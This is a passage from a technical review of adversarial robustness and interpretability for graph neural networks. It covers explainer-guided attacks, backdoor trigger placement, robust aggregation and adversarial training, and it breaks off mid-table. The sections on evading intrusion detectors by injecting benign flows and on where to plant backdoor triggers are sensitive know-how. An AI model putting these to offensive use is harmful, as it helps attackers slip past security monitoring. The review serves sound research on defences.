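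A counterfactual and an adversarial example differ mainly in whether the new prediction is wrong. If a chemist removes the nitro group from a mutagenic molecule and the model changes its answer to "not mutagenic", the removal is a good counterfactual explanation, and the model may well be right. In an adversarial example, the correct label stays the same but the prediction becomes wrong. A defender who trained a model to resist every counterfactual would teach it to ignore real evidence. The flip rates for ATEX-CF do not separate the two cases, because they count any change from the model's original prediction, including a change from a wrong answer to the right one.

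An explanation should be short and plausible enough for a person to learn from, while an attacker can use any change that fits the budget and escapes notice. Counterfactual methods also hold the model's weights fixed, so they cannot show what an attacker could achieve by poisoning the training graph, as Metattack does.

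## Whether attacks guided by explanations do more damage

If an explainer finds a model's real weak points, an attacker who follows its ranking should do more damage than one who makes the same number of changes at random. This comparison is needed because random changes can also greatly reduce a GNN's accuracy. Beating random changes is an easier test than matching Nettack, and deletions guided by GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did not match Nettack on real graphs.

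### A test on network intrusion detectors

*Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) runs this test on detectors of malicious network traffic. Each node in the graphs is a flow, the record of one communication between two hosts, and an edge joins two flows that share a host. A GraphSAGE model labels each flow as benign or malicious, using the features of the flow and its neighbours.

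A separate detector was trained for each of 13 threats: five botnets from the CTU-13 dataset and eight kinds of attack from ToN-IoT. On traffic without adversarial changes, the detectors' average recall (the share of malicious flows they caught) was 0.910 on CTU-13 and 0.994 on ToN-IoT.

An attacker who controls some of the hosts wants their malicious flows to go unnoticed. The attacker usually can't delete traffic records, but can send extra, harmless traffic from those hosts, which surrounds the malicious flows with benign neighbours. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) introduced this attack using benign flows picked at random.

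Galli and colleagues let explainers pick the flows instead. Integrated Gradients, Saliency, GNNExplainer, GraphMask and a dummy explainer that gave out random scores each ranked the flows in the test graph. For each explainer, the attack drew on the top 10% of benign flows, copied them, and changed the source address to that of a compromised host. It added 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 copies per compromised host. The measure of damage was attack severity:

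$$\text{AS} = 1 - \frac{\text{recall after the attack}}{\text{recall before the attack}}$$

A severity of 0 means the detector catches as much as before, and 1 means it catches nothing. The table gives the mean severity over the five numbers of copies, for the two datasets and for some individual threats.

| Threat | Random | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | GNNExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
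| **CTU-13, mean** | 0.296 | 0.422 | 0.347 | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Murlo | 0.668 | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.675 | 0.478 |
| Menti | 0.457 | 0.728 | 0.538 | 0.402 | 0.529 |
| Neris | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| **ToN-IoT, mean** | 0.126 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| DoS | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| DDoS | 0.108 | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.102 | 0.273 |
| Password cracking | 0.104 | 0.223 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 0.173 |

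Only Integrated Gradients beat random choice on both datasets. GNNExplainer did slightly worse than random choice on both, and did worse on ten of the 13 individual threats. Saliency beat random choice on CTU-13 but did worse on ToN-IoT, where an attacker using it against the password-cracking detector would have done a quarter as much damage as one choosing at random.

The results table includes no variance, so small differences may be noise, such as the one between Saliency (0.237) and Integrated Gradients (0.233) on the Rbot botnet. But Integrated Gradients beat random choice on all 13 threats. If its ranking were no better than random, the chance of that would be about 1 in 8,000, assuming the threats are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, so the real chance is probably higher.

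Random choice achieved 70% of the severity of Integrated Gradients on CTU-13 and 65% on ToN-IoT, so adding benign flows did most of the damage even without explanations to guide the attack. On CTU-13, the gap came mostly from the botnets Menti and Murlo, which had the smallest test sets, with 551 and 215 malicious flows. For Murlo, average recall fell from 0.96 to about 0.10 with Integrated Gradients and 0.32 with random choice. For the other three botnets, severity was only 0.03 to 0.05 higher with Integrated Gradients than with random choice.

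The number of hosts the attacker controls may matter more than the choice of flows. In Venturi and colleagues' experiments with random flows, the DoS detector's performance hardly changed no matter how many flows they added per host. They suggest this is because its test set had only 202 compromised nodes, the fewest of any ToN-IoT threat.

It is also unclear what the ranking identified. An explainer scores a flow in its original place in the graph, but the attack puts a copy somewhere else. The copy keeps its features and gets new neighbours, so a score that reflected the original flow's position is much less relevant to the copy. This may have put GNNExplainer and GraphMask at a disadvantage, because Galli and colleagues chose them to represent structure, whereas they computed the Integrated Gradients and Saliency scores from the flows' features. They take the success of Integrated Gradients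 as a sign that features matter to the detector, but this can't fully explain the result, since Saliency also scored features and did worse than random on ToN-IoT.

The attacker in the experiment also knew more than the one in the scenario. Galli and colleagues describe an intruder who knows nothing of the detector's parameters, but they ran the explainers on the detectors themselves, and Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients. A real intruder would have to train a substitute model first, and the substitute's rankings might transfer poorly to the detector. The results also don't show that the rankings help a defender, because the defence in Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, trains on extra edges between low-degree nodes and uses no explainer.

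### An earlier study on citation graphs

Two years earlier, *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation* (Chanda, Heidari Gheshlaghi and Yahya Soltani, 2023) used explainers to choose where to add and delete edges. The white-box evasion attack was meant to lower accuracy over all the test nodes. The experiments used Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, with a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network (GAT) as the target models.

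The attack first ran GNNExplainer or PGExplainer on every node, kept the top-ranked edges for each, and treated the endpoints of all these edges as "important" nodes. It then added edges at random between important nodes of different classes and deleted edges at random between important nodes of the same class.

The table gives some of the misclassification rates. The insertion-heavy attacks changed the number of edges by less than 5%, and the deletion-heavy ones changed it by much more.

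| Graph and model | Clean | GNNExplainer, mostly insertions | GNNExplainer, mostly deletions | PGExplainer, mostly insertions | PGExplainer, mostly deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 18.8% | 35.5% | 30.4% | 27.1% | 26.4% |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 28.3% | 51.7% | 39.6% | 38.8% | 36.5% |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 22.7% | 44.8% | 23.8% | 23.1% | 22.0% |

Inserting edges between classes did more damage than deleting edges within a class, even though the deletion-heavy attacks changed the edge count more. On PubMed, deletions had almost no effect. This is consistent with message passing, since deleting an edge removes only one of several similar neighbours, while inserting one brings in features from the wrong class. Metattack also tends to add edges between classes, which fits this result.

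Chanda and colleagues define the 5% figure as the difference in edge count between the original and altered graphs. Read literally, this definition lets insertions and deletions cancel out, so an attack could change more than 5% of the edges and still stay within the limit.

The evidence that the explainer itself helped is weaker. On Cora, Chanda and colleagues repeated the attack over all the nodes instead of only the important ones, and the misclassification rate was lower at every ratio of insertions to deletions they tried. They call this unequivocal proof, but they didn't compare the important nodes with an equally large random set, so some of the gain could come from concentrating the edits in one part of the graph. The set also may not have been very selective. They kept two edges for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes, so the combined list could hold up to 5,416 of the 10,556 adjacency matrix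 entries that record an edge.

### Gradient-based attacks

An attacker with access to the model can also use the gradient of the loss to choose edges, without a separate explainer. Chanda and colleagues compared their attack with two gradient-based attacks, Metattack and min-max. Under their attack, 33.1% of nodes on Cora and 47.8% on CiteSeer were misclassified, after they adjusted their own rates for differences in clean accuracy. The rates were 32.7% and 46.3% under Metattack, and 31.0% and 40.0% under min-max.

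These figures don't support a ranking because the attacks were tested under different conditions. The Metattack results are for DeepWalk, a method that learns node representations from random walks. Metattack also poisons the training graph, whereas Chanda and colleagues altered the graph only at test time. On CiteSeer, they also compared their result for a GAT with min-max's result for a GCN. At most, the comparison suggests that the explainer-guided attack was in the same range as the others.

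Some explainers use much the same calculations as gradient-based attacks. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) treats the derivatives of a model's output with respect to the adjacency matrix as an explanation method, and attackers rank edges by much the same derivatives. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Integrated Gradients, another explanation method, to choose which edges and features to attack, six years before Galli and colleagues' test.

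Wu and colleagues' version of the method can score missing edges, which the usual version can't. They score deletions along the usual path, which starts from a graph with no edges. For additions, they use a path between the original graph and one with every possible edge. In the toy classifier from the first section, where only the edge to d is missing, that edge gets a score with a magnitude of 0.345, which is exactly the size of the effect of adding it. The scores aren't exact for a real graph, because it has far more missing edges and the path adds them all at once.

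Wu and colleagues attacked 100 random nodes in each of three graphs and retrained the GCN on the altered graph. The GCN still classified 4% to 6% of the nodes correctly when they chose the changes using plain gradients, and at most 1% when they used Integrated Gradients. On a separate set of 40 Cora-ML nodes, the GCN classified none correctly after the Integrated Gradients attack and one correctly after Nettack. Integrated Gradients therefore made the attacks more damaging, but there was little room for improvement because the simpler attacks already caused the GCN to misclassify almost every node.

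These results look much stronger than those for GNNExplainer's rankings, because Wu and colleagues scored each possible change, including additions, by its estimated effect on the target's prediction. An attacker who can compute such scores gains little from ranking existing edges by importance.

### Backdoors work better in unimportant places

A backdoor attack can work less well when its trigger is placed on the nodes an explainer ranks as most important. Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, used GNNExplainer to choose where in a graph to plant the trigger. They replaced the connections among the most important nodes, the least important nodes, or nodes picked at random, and tested two kinds of GNN on a set of molecules and a set of Facebook activity graphs. In three of the four cases, using the least important nodes worked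 about as well as using random ones, and both worked better than using the most important nodes.

In a follow-up on node classification, *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (2023), Xu, Abad and Picek planted the trigger in a node's features instead of its edges. They overwrote 5% of the features, either those GNNExplainer ranked highest or those it ranked lowest.

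| Graph and model | Success with the most important features | Success with the least important features |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| Cora, GAT | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 98.5% | 99.9% |

The differences are mostly small, but they are all in the same direction, and the standard deviations over ten runs were below 0.3 points. The likely reason is that a backdoor works by making the model learn a new pattern, and if the trigger uses the features that identify the original class, the model has to learn two patterns from the same features. When the attack failed on the GCN trained on Cora, the model had given the node its original label.

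An explainer could therefore appear to help an attacker, hinder them or make no difference, depending on which attack is tested. A defender who protected only the parts of each graph that the explainer ranked highest would leave the better positions for a backdoor attack unprotected.

### Damage is weak evidence of a faithful explanation

Galli and colleagues present their test as a way to find the most accurate explainer. This assumes that rankings that help cause more damage also better reflect what the model relies on. Defenders may not need this assumption if they only want to predict attacks, but they do need it if they want to know why the model fails.

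Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) evaluated explainers differently in *GInX-Eval* and got nearly the opposite ranking. They removed the edges that each explainer ranked highest, fine-tuned the model on the reduced graphs and then measured its accuracy. Fine-tuning lets the model adapt to graphs with missing edges, so any remaining drop in accuracy should come from losing the information those edges carried. Across six graph-classification datasets, Integrated Gradients was no better than removing edges at random, while GNNExplainer was among the best methods.

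They also showed why damage alone can be misleading. On one synthetic dataset, they built a deliberately wrong explanation that ranked the uninformative edges first. Removing those edges lowered the original model's accuracy but not the fine-tuned model's. The original model's accuracy fell because the graphs were unfamiliar, not because they had lost evidence. Galli and colleagues add flows instead of removing them, partly to avoid this problem, but adding 20 flows from every compromised host could also make a graph unfamiliar.

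The reversal doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients is unfaithful. Amara and colleagues worked on molecules, image graphs and synthetic patterns, with different models. On all but one of the datasets with known explanations, removing random edges reduced performance about as much as removing the correct ones, so their test often couldn't distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one. Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures, from what the original model used to what a model could have learned from the remaining edges.

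Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, evaluate an explanation by attacking the rest of the graph. They define the explanation's robustness as the smallest number of edge changes outside it that would flip the prediction. This number is hard to compute, and sometimes no such changes exist, so in practice they make random changes outside the explanation and average the effect on the prediction, giving less weight to graphs unlike the training data. They rate an explanation as better when this average effect is smaller.

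This assumes that if an explanation contains the evidence for a prediction, changes elsewhere should make little difference. The toy classifier is a counterexample. The edge to a passes both fidelity tests, but adding the edge to d flips the prediction, so the edge to a has the lowest possible robustness by Fang and colleagues' first definition.

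## Weaknesses in a model's architecture and neurons, and the design changes they suggest

Adding the edge to d flips the toy classifier's prediction because the classifier takes an average, which one extreme value can shift by a large amount. This fault affects every node, so explaining predictions one at a time is a slow way to find it. Some researchers have instead looked for weaknesses in the whole model by comparing architectures or tracing what happens inside the network.

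Comparing two models can show which one withstands attacks better, but to learn why, researchers have to change only the suspected part. They have done this most convincingly for averaging.

### Averaging as a weak point

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and tried every possible change to a single edge at each node. Adding one edge could change the prediction for 79.6% of the nodes, while deleting one could change it for only 14.3%. On Citeseer the figures were 84.7% and 13.8%. The rates for adding an edge are far above the roughly 30% that Nettack reached with one change in the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues. The two studies chose their target nodes differently, and an exhaustive search always finds the best edge, whereas Nettack estimates it using a surrogate model.

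Chen and colleagues attribute the GCN's vulnerability to the weighted mean it takes over each node's neighbourhood. They measure the mean's fragility by its breakdown point, a concept from robust statistics that refers to the smallest share of planted values that can push the result arbitrarily far. Adding a single planted value to the $n$ values a node averages, including its own, is enough, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible. The median has a breakdown point of $1/2$, the highest possible.

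They therefore replaced the weighted mean with the median, taken separately for each entry of the representation, and kept the rest of the GCN. The same replacement in the toy classifier gives these results:

| Change to the graph | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Delete the edge to a | −0.033 | 0.2 |
| Add an edge to d (feature −1.5) | −0.12 | 0.2 |
| Add edges to d and to a second node like it | −0.35 | −0.3 |

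With the median, the prediction stays positive after the attacker adds d, and would even if d's feature were −1,000. Adding a second node like d flips it, although only two of the six values are then planted, well below the median's breakdown point of one half. The breakdown point is the share of planted values at which an attacker can move the output without limit, and a much smaller share can be enough to flip a prediction.

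Using the median barely affected accuracy on clean graphs. On Cora, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 86.6% for the ordinary GCN. Chen and colleagues then ran Nettack with budgets of one to five changes and combined the accuracies into one score, giving more weight to larger budgets. The median scored 31% of the maximum on Cora and 25% on PubMed, compared with 14% and 8% for the ordinary GCN. Because only the aggregation rule had changed, this is good evidence that averaging causes part of the weakness. However, Nettack chooses its changes using a surrogate model with a weighted mean, so the attack was not designed to beat a median.

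### Robust aggregators under stronger attacks

Other groups developed similar aggregators. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) had already proposed the Soft Medoid, which also has a breakdown point of one half. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced the Soft Median, a weighted average in which the neighbours closest to the median count most. It combines the Soft Median with diffusion, which also links each node to others a short random walk away. According to the paper, the Soft Median would lose much of its robustness without diffusion.

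Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, attacked the Soft Median with full knowledge of how it works. The defence still did better than an undefended GCN in some settings, but by less than its developers had reported. Their strongest attacks on it relied unusually heavily on deleting edges. An attacker who knows that the model discounts outliers can remove genuine neighbours instead of adding false ones.

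The advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. Hou, Feng and colleagues ran adaptive evasion attacks on individual nodes of Cora-ML in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023). The table gives accuracy on the attacked nodes, with the budget as a percentage of the target's degree. The last row is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges.

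| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Soft Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.7% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

The Soft Median did far better than the GCN at moderate attack budgets. But when the attacker could change half as many edges as the target had, ignoring the graph would have worked better.

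Hou and colleagues explain the decline as an accumulating bias. A median limits how far each planted neighbour can pull the result but doesn't cancel the pull, so the pulls add up, as they do when the second node joins d in the toy example. Their own design, RUNG, gives an edge the weight

$$W_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the distance between the representations of the two nodes, adjusted for their degrees, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. Beyond the threshold the weight is zero, so a very different neighbour has no pull at all. When Hou and colleagues examined the edges that attackers added against RUNG, they found mostly pairs of similar nodes, which suggests that the design had closed off the more damaging choices.

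RUNG stayed much more accurate under attack than the Soft Median, but at budgets of 50% and above it was not clearly more accurate than the MLP, because results varied widely between runs. RUNG begins with an MLP and then aggregates over edges, so under heavy attack it may mostly be relying on each node's own features. That is still useful, because RUNG was 11 points more accurate than the MLP when there was no attack.

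RUNG prunes edges between dissimilar nodes. Ngo and colleagues found it to be the best defence on the two heterophilous graphs they tested, even though edges in such graphs often join different classes. With one edge change, no evasion attack made it misclassify more than 3% of targets, although poisoning attacks did so for up to 21%. Those attacks weren't designed to get around RUNG, so they are a weaker test than Hou and colleagues' own.

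### Comparing eight architectures

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu et al., 2024) covers many more possible causes. Wu and colleagues varied the regularity of the training graph, the architecture and the number of layers, and derived 11 guidelines for designing robust GNNs. They compared eight architectures on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Amazon Photo, a graph of products that customers buy together. They poisoned these graphs with Metattack, Nettack and random edge changes.

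They mainly recommend diffusion models such as APPNP and AirGNN, which spread information over longer distances while retaining some of each node's original signal. They also warn that GraphSAGE and GIN, which rely on local neighbourhoods, are "highly vulnerable". The table gives accuracy on two of the graphs before and after Metattack changed 10% of the edges.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Amazon Photo, clean | Amazon Photo, attacked |
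|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5% | 64.6% | 87.0% | 60.9% |
| GAT | 75.5% | 64.7% | 91.7% | 70.5% |
| APPNP | 76.2% | 66.0% | 92.1% | 80.2% |
| AirGNN | 76.6% | 67.6% | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2% | 60.3% | 65.1% | 48.8% |
| GIN | 70.2% | 60.5% | 29.6% | 27.4% |

The evidence favours diffusion on Amazon Photo, where APPNP lost 12 points and the GCN lost 26. On Cora, the diffusion models finished with higher accuracy mainly because they started with higher accuracy. GraphSAGE lost 6 points there, fewer than either diffusion model. But AirGNN did poorly against Nettack on PubMed, where its accuracy with two changes per target was 30%, compared with 78% for APPNP and 77% for GraphSAGE.

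This probably explains much of the conflict with Ngo and colleagues, who found GraphSAGE the most resilient undefended model. They targeted only correctly classified nodes, so a model's ordinary mistakes didn't count against it. In their tests, tuning the models also changed one attack's success rate against GIN by 15 points on average. Wu and colleagues trained all eight architectures for 200 rounds with the same dropout rate, and GIN's 30% accuracy on the clean Amazon Photo graph suggests these settings didn't suit every model.

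Training settings can matter as much as the architecture. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, found robustness gaps of up to 50% between models that differed in how their weights were initialised. For a GCN with $T$ layers, they proved that the harm from a fixed budget of feature changes is at most proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^{t}\,\big\|W_0^{(i)}\big\| + 2^{t+1}\,\big\|W_*^{(i)}\big\|\right)$$

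where $t$ is the number of passes over the training data, $W_0^{(i)}$ holds the initial weights of layer $i$, and $W_*^{(i)}$ holds the weights towards which training converges. The bound suggests starting with small weights and not training for too long. It is too loose to predict a model's actual robustness, since it roughly doubles for each layer with every pass, although Ennadir and colleagues note that the growth is close to linear when the learning rate is small. Any comparison of architectures that ignores initialisation may therefore credit the design with an effect of the training.

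### Regular graphs and deeper models

Wu and colleagues' first guideline is to avoid training on highly regular graphs. They generated graphs made up of communities and varied the share of each node's links that led outside its community, from 0% to 10%. After Nettack made four changes per target, a GCN's accuracy was 15% when no links led outside, 10% when 4% did, 93% when 6% did and 71% when 10% did. They conclude that moderate irregularity helps a model withstand attack.

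The numbers are too erratic to support this. At the 6% share, accuracy was 61% after two changes and 93% after four, though allowing the attacker more changes should never help the defender. Differences between the graphs or target nodes may explain the jump better than regularity does.

The evidence on depth is also hard to interpret. When GCNs with two, three and four layers had the same training data, accuracy under Metattack rose and then fell with depth. It rose steadily when Wu and colleagues gave the deeper models more data, and they recommend larger models where data is plentiful. But extra data also helped models of the same depth, so the data may account for much of the gain. They also advise against overly large models, because attacks designed on a shallow GCN worked well against deeper ones. Some of these attacks did more damage than attacks designed for the deeper model itself,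 so the accuracy figures overstate how well that model would withstand the best attack.

### Decision surfaces and sensitive neurons

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of robustness inside the models. For an input $\mathcal{G}$ with correct class $t$, they define the decision surface as

$$S(\mathcal{G}) = Z(\mathcal{G})_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z(\mathcal{G})_i$$

where $Z(\mathcal{G})_i$ is the model's score for class $i$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. A positive value means that the prediction is correct, and a large one means that the correct class wins by a wide margin. Under Metattack on Cora, APPNP had the highest values, while ChebNet, another of the eight models, and GraphSAGE had low ones.

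They take this as a reason to build models that separate the classes clearly. But the measure is positive exactly when the model is right, so it must track accuracy to some extent. Its size also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling all of them would double $S$ without changing any prediction. The decision surface may help identify nodes close to being misclassified, but a defender couldn't use it to work out what to change in the model.

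Neuron sensitivity is potentially more useful, because it points to particular parts of the network. For a neuron $\mathcal{M}$ and $N$ pairs of clean inputs $x_i$ and attacked inputs $\bar{x}_i$, it is the average change in the neuron's output:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\dim(\mathcal{M}(x_i))}\,\big\|\mathcal{M}(x_i) - \mathcal{M}(\bar{x}_i)\big\|$$

Wu and colleagues compared the weights of a two-layer GCN trained on the clean graph with its weights after training on the attacked one. Most weights hardly changed, but a small number changed a lot. If most of the change is concentrated in a few neurons, a defender might be able to repair only those. Wu and colleagues conclude that "locating and repairing sensitive neurons can enhance robustness", but they didn't test a repair.

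The weight changes don't show that a repair would work. Weights can also differ between two training runs on the same graph, so the changes need to be compared with that normal variation. Even a weight that the attack changed may have little effect on the wrong predictions. A direct test would restore the suspect weights to their clean values and measure how much accuracy returns, then do the same for an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

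### Circuits in graph networks

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, has methods for such tests. Researchers in this field often look for circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, where nodes are model components and edges show how information flows between them. The computational graph is separate from the graph that a GNN takes as input.

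In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) made what they believe is the first attempt to find circuits in GNNs automatically. MINAR scores each connection between two neurons by comparing a clean input with a corrupted one. It multiplies the change in the first neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss at the second, then averages the result over the nodes of the input graph. The most direct method, removing a connection and measuring how the output changes, would take a separate run for every connection. MINAR then builds the circuit from complete paths from input to output that contain the highest-scoring connections.

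In a GNN trained to compute shortest distances from a source node using the same steps as the Bellman-Ford algorithm, MINAR picked out 10 of the 18,240 connections, the minimum that theory predicts for this task. Those 10 connections alone had a test error of 0.055, slightly below the full network's 0.058, and removing them raised the error to about 21,900. They were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, which Wu and colleagues didn't establish for their sensitive neurons.

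A second network learned to compute distances and predict whether a node was reachable from the source. It labelled reachability perfectly on the test set, but its circuit showed that it did this by multiplying its distance estimate by a negative number and adding a constant, without separately checking for a path. This shortcut might make the network label a reachable node as unreachable if the path to it is very long.

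He and colleagues didn't attack either network or try to repair the shortcut, so their work doesn't yet show that MINAR's circuits can be used to find or fix adversarial weaknesses in GNNs. The networks also weren't much like those that attackers usually target, because they learned exact algorithms and training pushed most of their weights towards zero. In a denser network trained on seven algorithms, MINAR still found useful circuits, but a simple score based on each weight's gradient often did better than MINAR's more elaborate scores.

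Applying MINAR to structural attacks would also require changing the method. MINAR compares activations one to one, so its corrupted inputs have different node and edge features but keep the same nodes and edges. An attack that adds an edge creates a message with no counterpart in the clean graph, and MINAR has no rule for scoring that message.

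## Conventional adversarial training on graphs

To repair neurons or change an aggregation rule, a defender needs some idea of where the model is weak. Adversarial training doesn't require this, because the attacks used in training find the weaknesses automatically. Using an explainer adds work, so a defence guided by explanations is only worth having if it beats the strongest version of adversarial training.

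### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest loss on the clean graph. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest loss on the worst graph an attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{A' \in \mathcal{B}(A)}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(A', X)_i,\, y_i\big)$$

The set $\mathcal{B}(A)$ contains every graph that the attacker can reach from $A$ within the budget, $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, and $\ell$ is the loss on one node. The inner maximisation is an evasion attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model to withstand it. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so training alternates between an approximate attack on the current model and a small update to the weights.

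### One round of training

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, run this loop with PR-BCD, an attack designed for large graphs. PR-BCD gives each pair of nodes a value $P_{uv}$ between 0 and 1 and builds the altered graph

$$A' = A + (1 - 2A) \odot P$$

A value of 1 adds the edge if it is missing and deletes it if it is present. Values in between give the edge a fractional weight, so the attack can use gradients. One round of training has six steps:

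1. Choose a random block of node pairs and leave all others unchanged. The citation graph ogbn-arxiv has about 14 billion pairs, so the attack considers only 3 million at a time there, and 500,000 on smaller graphs.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $P$, and move each value in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the values back to the budget. If they add up to more than $\Delta$, lower them all by the same amount, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, until they add up to $\Delta$.
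4. Replace the pairs with the lowest values by new random pairs, and return to step 2. During training, the attack takes 20 such steps.
5. Sample a real graph by changing each pair with probability $P_{uv}$.
6. Compute the loss on this graph and update the model's weights.

Suppose the budget is one change and step 2 gives three pairs the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. They add up to 1.6, so step 3 lowers each by 0.2, leaving 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Step 5 then changes the first pair with probability 70% and the second with probability 30%, so it makes one change on average.

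Each training round needs a new attack because the previous round changed the model's weights. Gosch and colleagues trained for ten rounds without attacks, then for up to 3,000 with them, stopping early if the loss on attacked validation nodes did not improve for 200 rounds. Each round with attacks took about 40 extra gradient computations, 20 to attack the training nodes and 20 to attack the validation nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, this took about 10 seconds per round. They tested the finished model with a stronger attack of at least 400 steps.

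### Why earlier evaluations were misleading

Before 2023, adversarial training had not become an established defence for GNNs. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies, all of which used a transductive setting, where the test nodes and their edges are in the graph during training, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments. This setting undermines tests of evasion attacks because the defender has already seen the clean graph. The defender could store that graph and substitute it for any altered one, so no attack would change a prediction. Gosch and colleagues prove that doing this with the model that has the lowest clean error is an optimal solution to the transductive min-max problem, even though the model has not learned to resist attacks.

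Many of the earlier methods leaked information about the clean graph through self-training, although they did not store the graph itself. In self-training, one model guesses the labels of the unlabelled nodes, and a second model trains on those guesses, called pseudo-labels, as well as on the true labels. In a transductive test, the pseudo-labels cover the test nodes and come from the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues re-examined a method that Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2019 and found that most of its robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training added only a little, and without self-training it could make a GCN less robust.

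They also trained a more flexible model against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained. Its accuracy on Cora was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after an attack of that size. The model had learned to match each node's features to its pseudo-label and ignore the edges.

Their solution was to train inductively, which means leaving the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and adding them only for evaluation. The model then can't memorise predictions for those nodes, and self-training is legitimate because the pseudo-labels no longer cover the test nodes. *EvA* (2025), which introduces an attack based on evolutionary search, tests adversarially trained models inductively for the same reason.

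### Learnable diffusion and a limit for each node

Gosch and colleagues also thought that the usual architectures were too rigid to benefit from adversarial training. A GCN always mixes a node's features with its neighbours' in the same proportions. They mainly used GPRGNN, which can learn the proportions. It processes each node's features with a small MLP, then spreads the results over the graph:

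$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{L}^k H\right)$$

$H$ is the output of the MLP, $\hat{L}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the GCN's update rule, and $K$ is 10. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ sets how much the model relies on information that has travelled $k$ steps. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model is an MLP that ignores the graph. APPNP uses the same formula with fixed coefficients, but GPRGNN learns them, so adversarial training can change how much the model relies on each node's neighbours.

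A variant of the toy classifier shows how this helps. It gives weight $w$ to the node's own feature, 0.2, and weight $1-w$ to the average of its neighbours' features. The original classifier has $w = 1/4$. Adding the edge to d lowers the neighbours' average from 0.233 to −0.2, so the prediction stays positive only if $w$ is above one half. Training against this attack would push $w$ above that level. But if the attacker could add any number of nodes like d, the neighbours' average would approach −1.5, and $w$ would have to be at least 0.88, which would make the model safe but mean that it hardly used the graph.

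The same thing happened in real models. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% allows 798 edge changes, but most nodes have fewer than three edges, so an attacker can completely rewire many neighbourhoods. GPRGNN models trained against such attackers relied mainly on $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$. Both coefficients mostly weight a node's own features, $\gamma_2$ because some of the information a node sends to its neighbours returns after two steps.

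Gosch and colleagues therefore developed LR-BCD, which limits the changes at each node, usually to half its degree, in addition to the overall budget. It goes through the proposed edge changes from the highest value down and accepts each one that fits the budget and the limits at both endpoints. Models trained against LR-BCD made more use of the wider graph. This is a modest example of interpretability guiding a defence, since the learned coefficients showed that the original attack was too permissive.

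The limit has the side effect of making the results look better. Half of one rounds down to zero, so the attacker can't add or delete any edge at a node that has only one. Models are easiest to mislead on these nodes. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, three of the strongest attacks misled undefended models on 88% of such nodes in Cora.

### Gains in robust accuracy

The table gives accuracy on the test nodes under an LR-BCD attack that could change up to 25% as many edges as those nodes had. Adversarial training used a budget of 20%.

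| Model and training | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 45.3% | 47.9% | 48.5% | 52.8% |
| GCN, self-training and adversarial training | 56.2% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Soft Median, ordinary | 61.5% | 62.7% | 65.5% | not tested |
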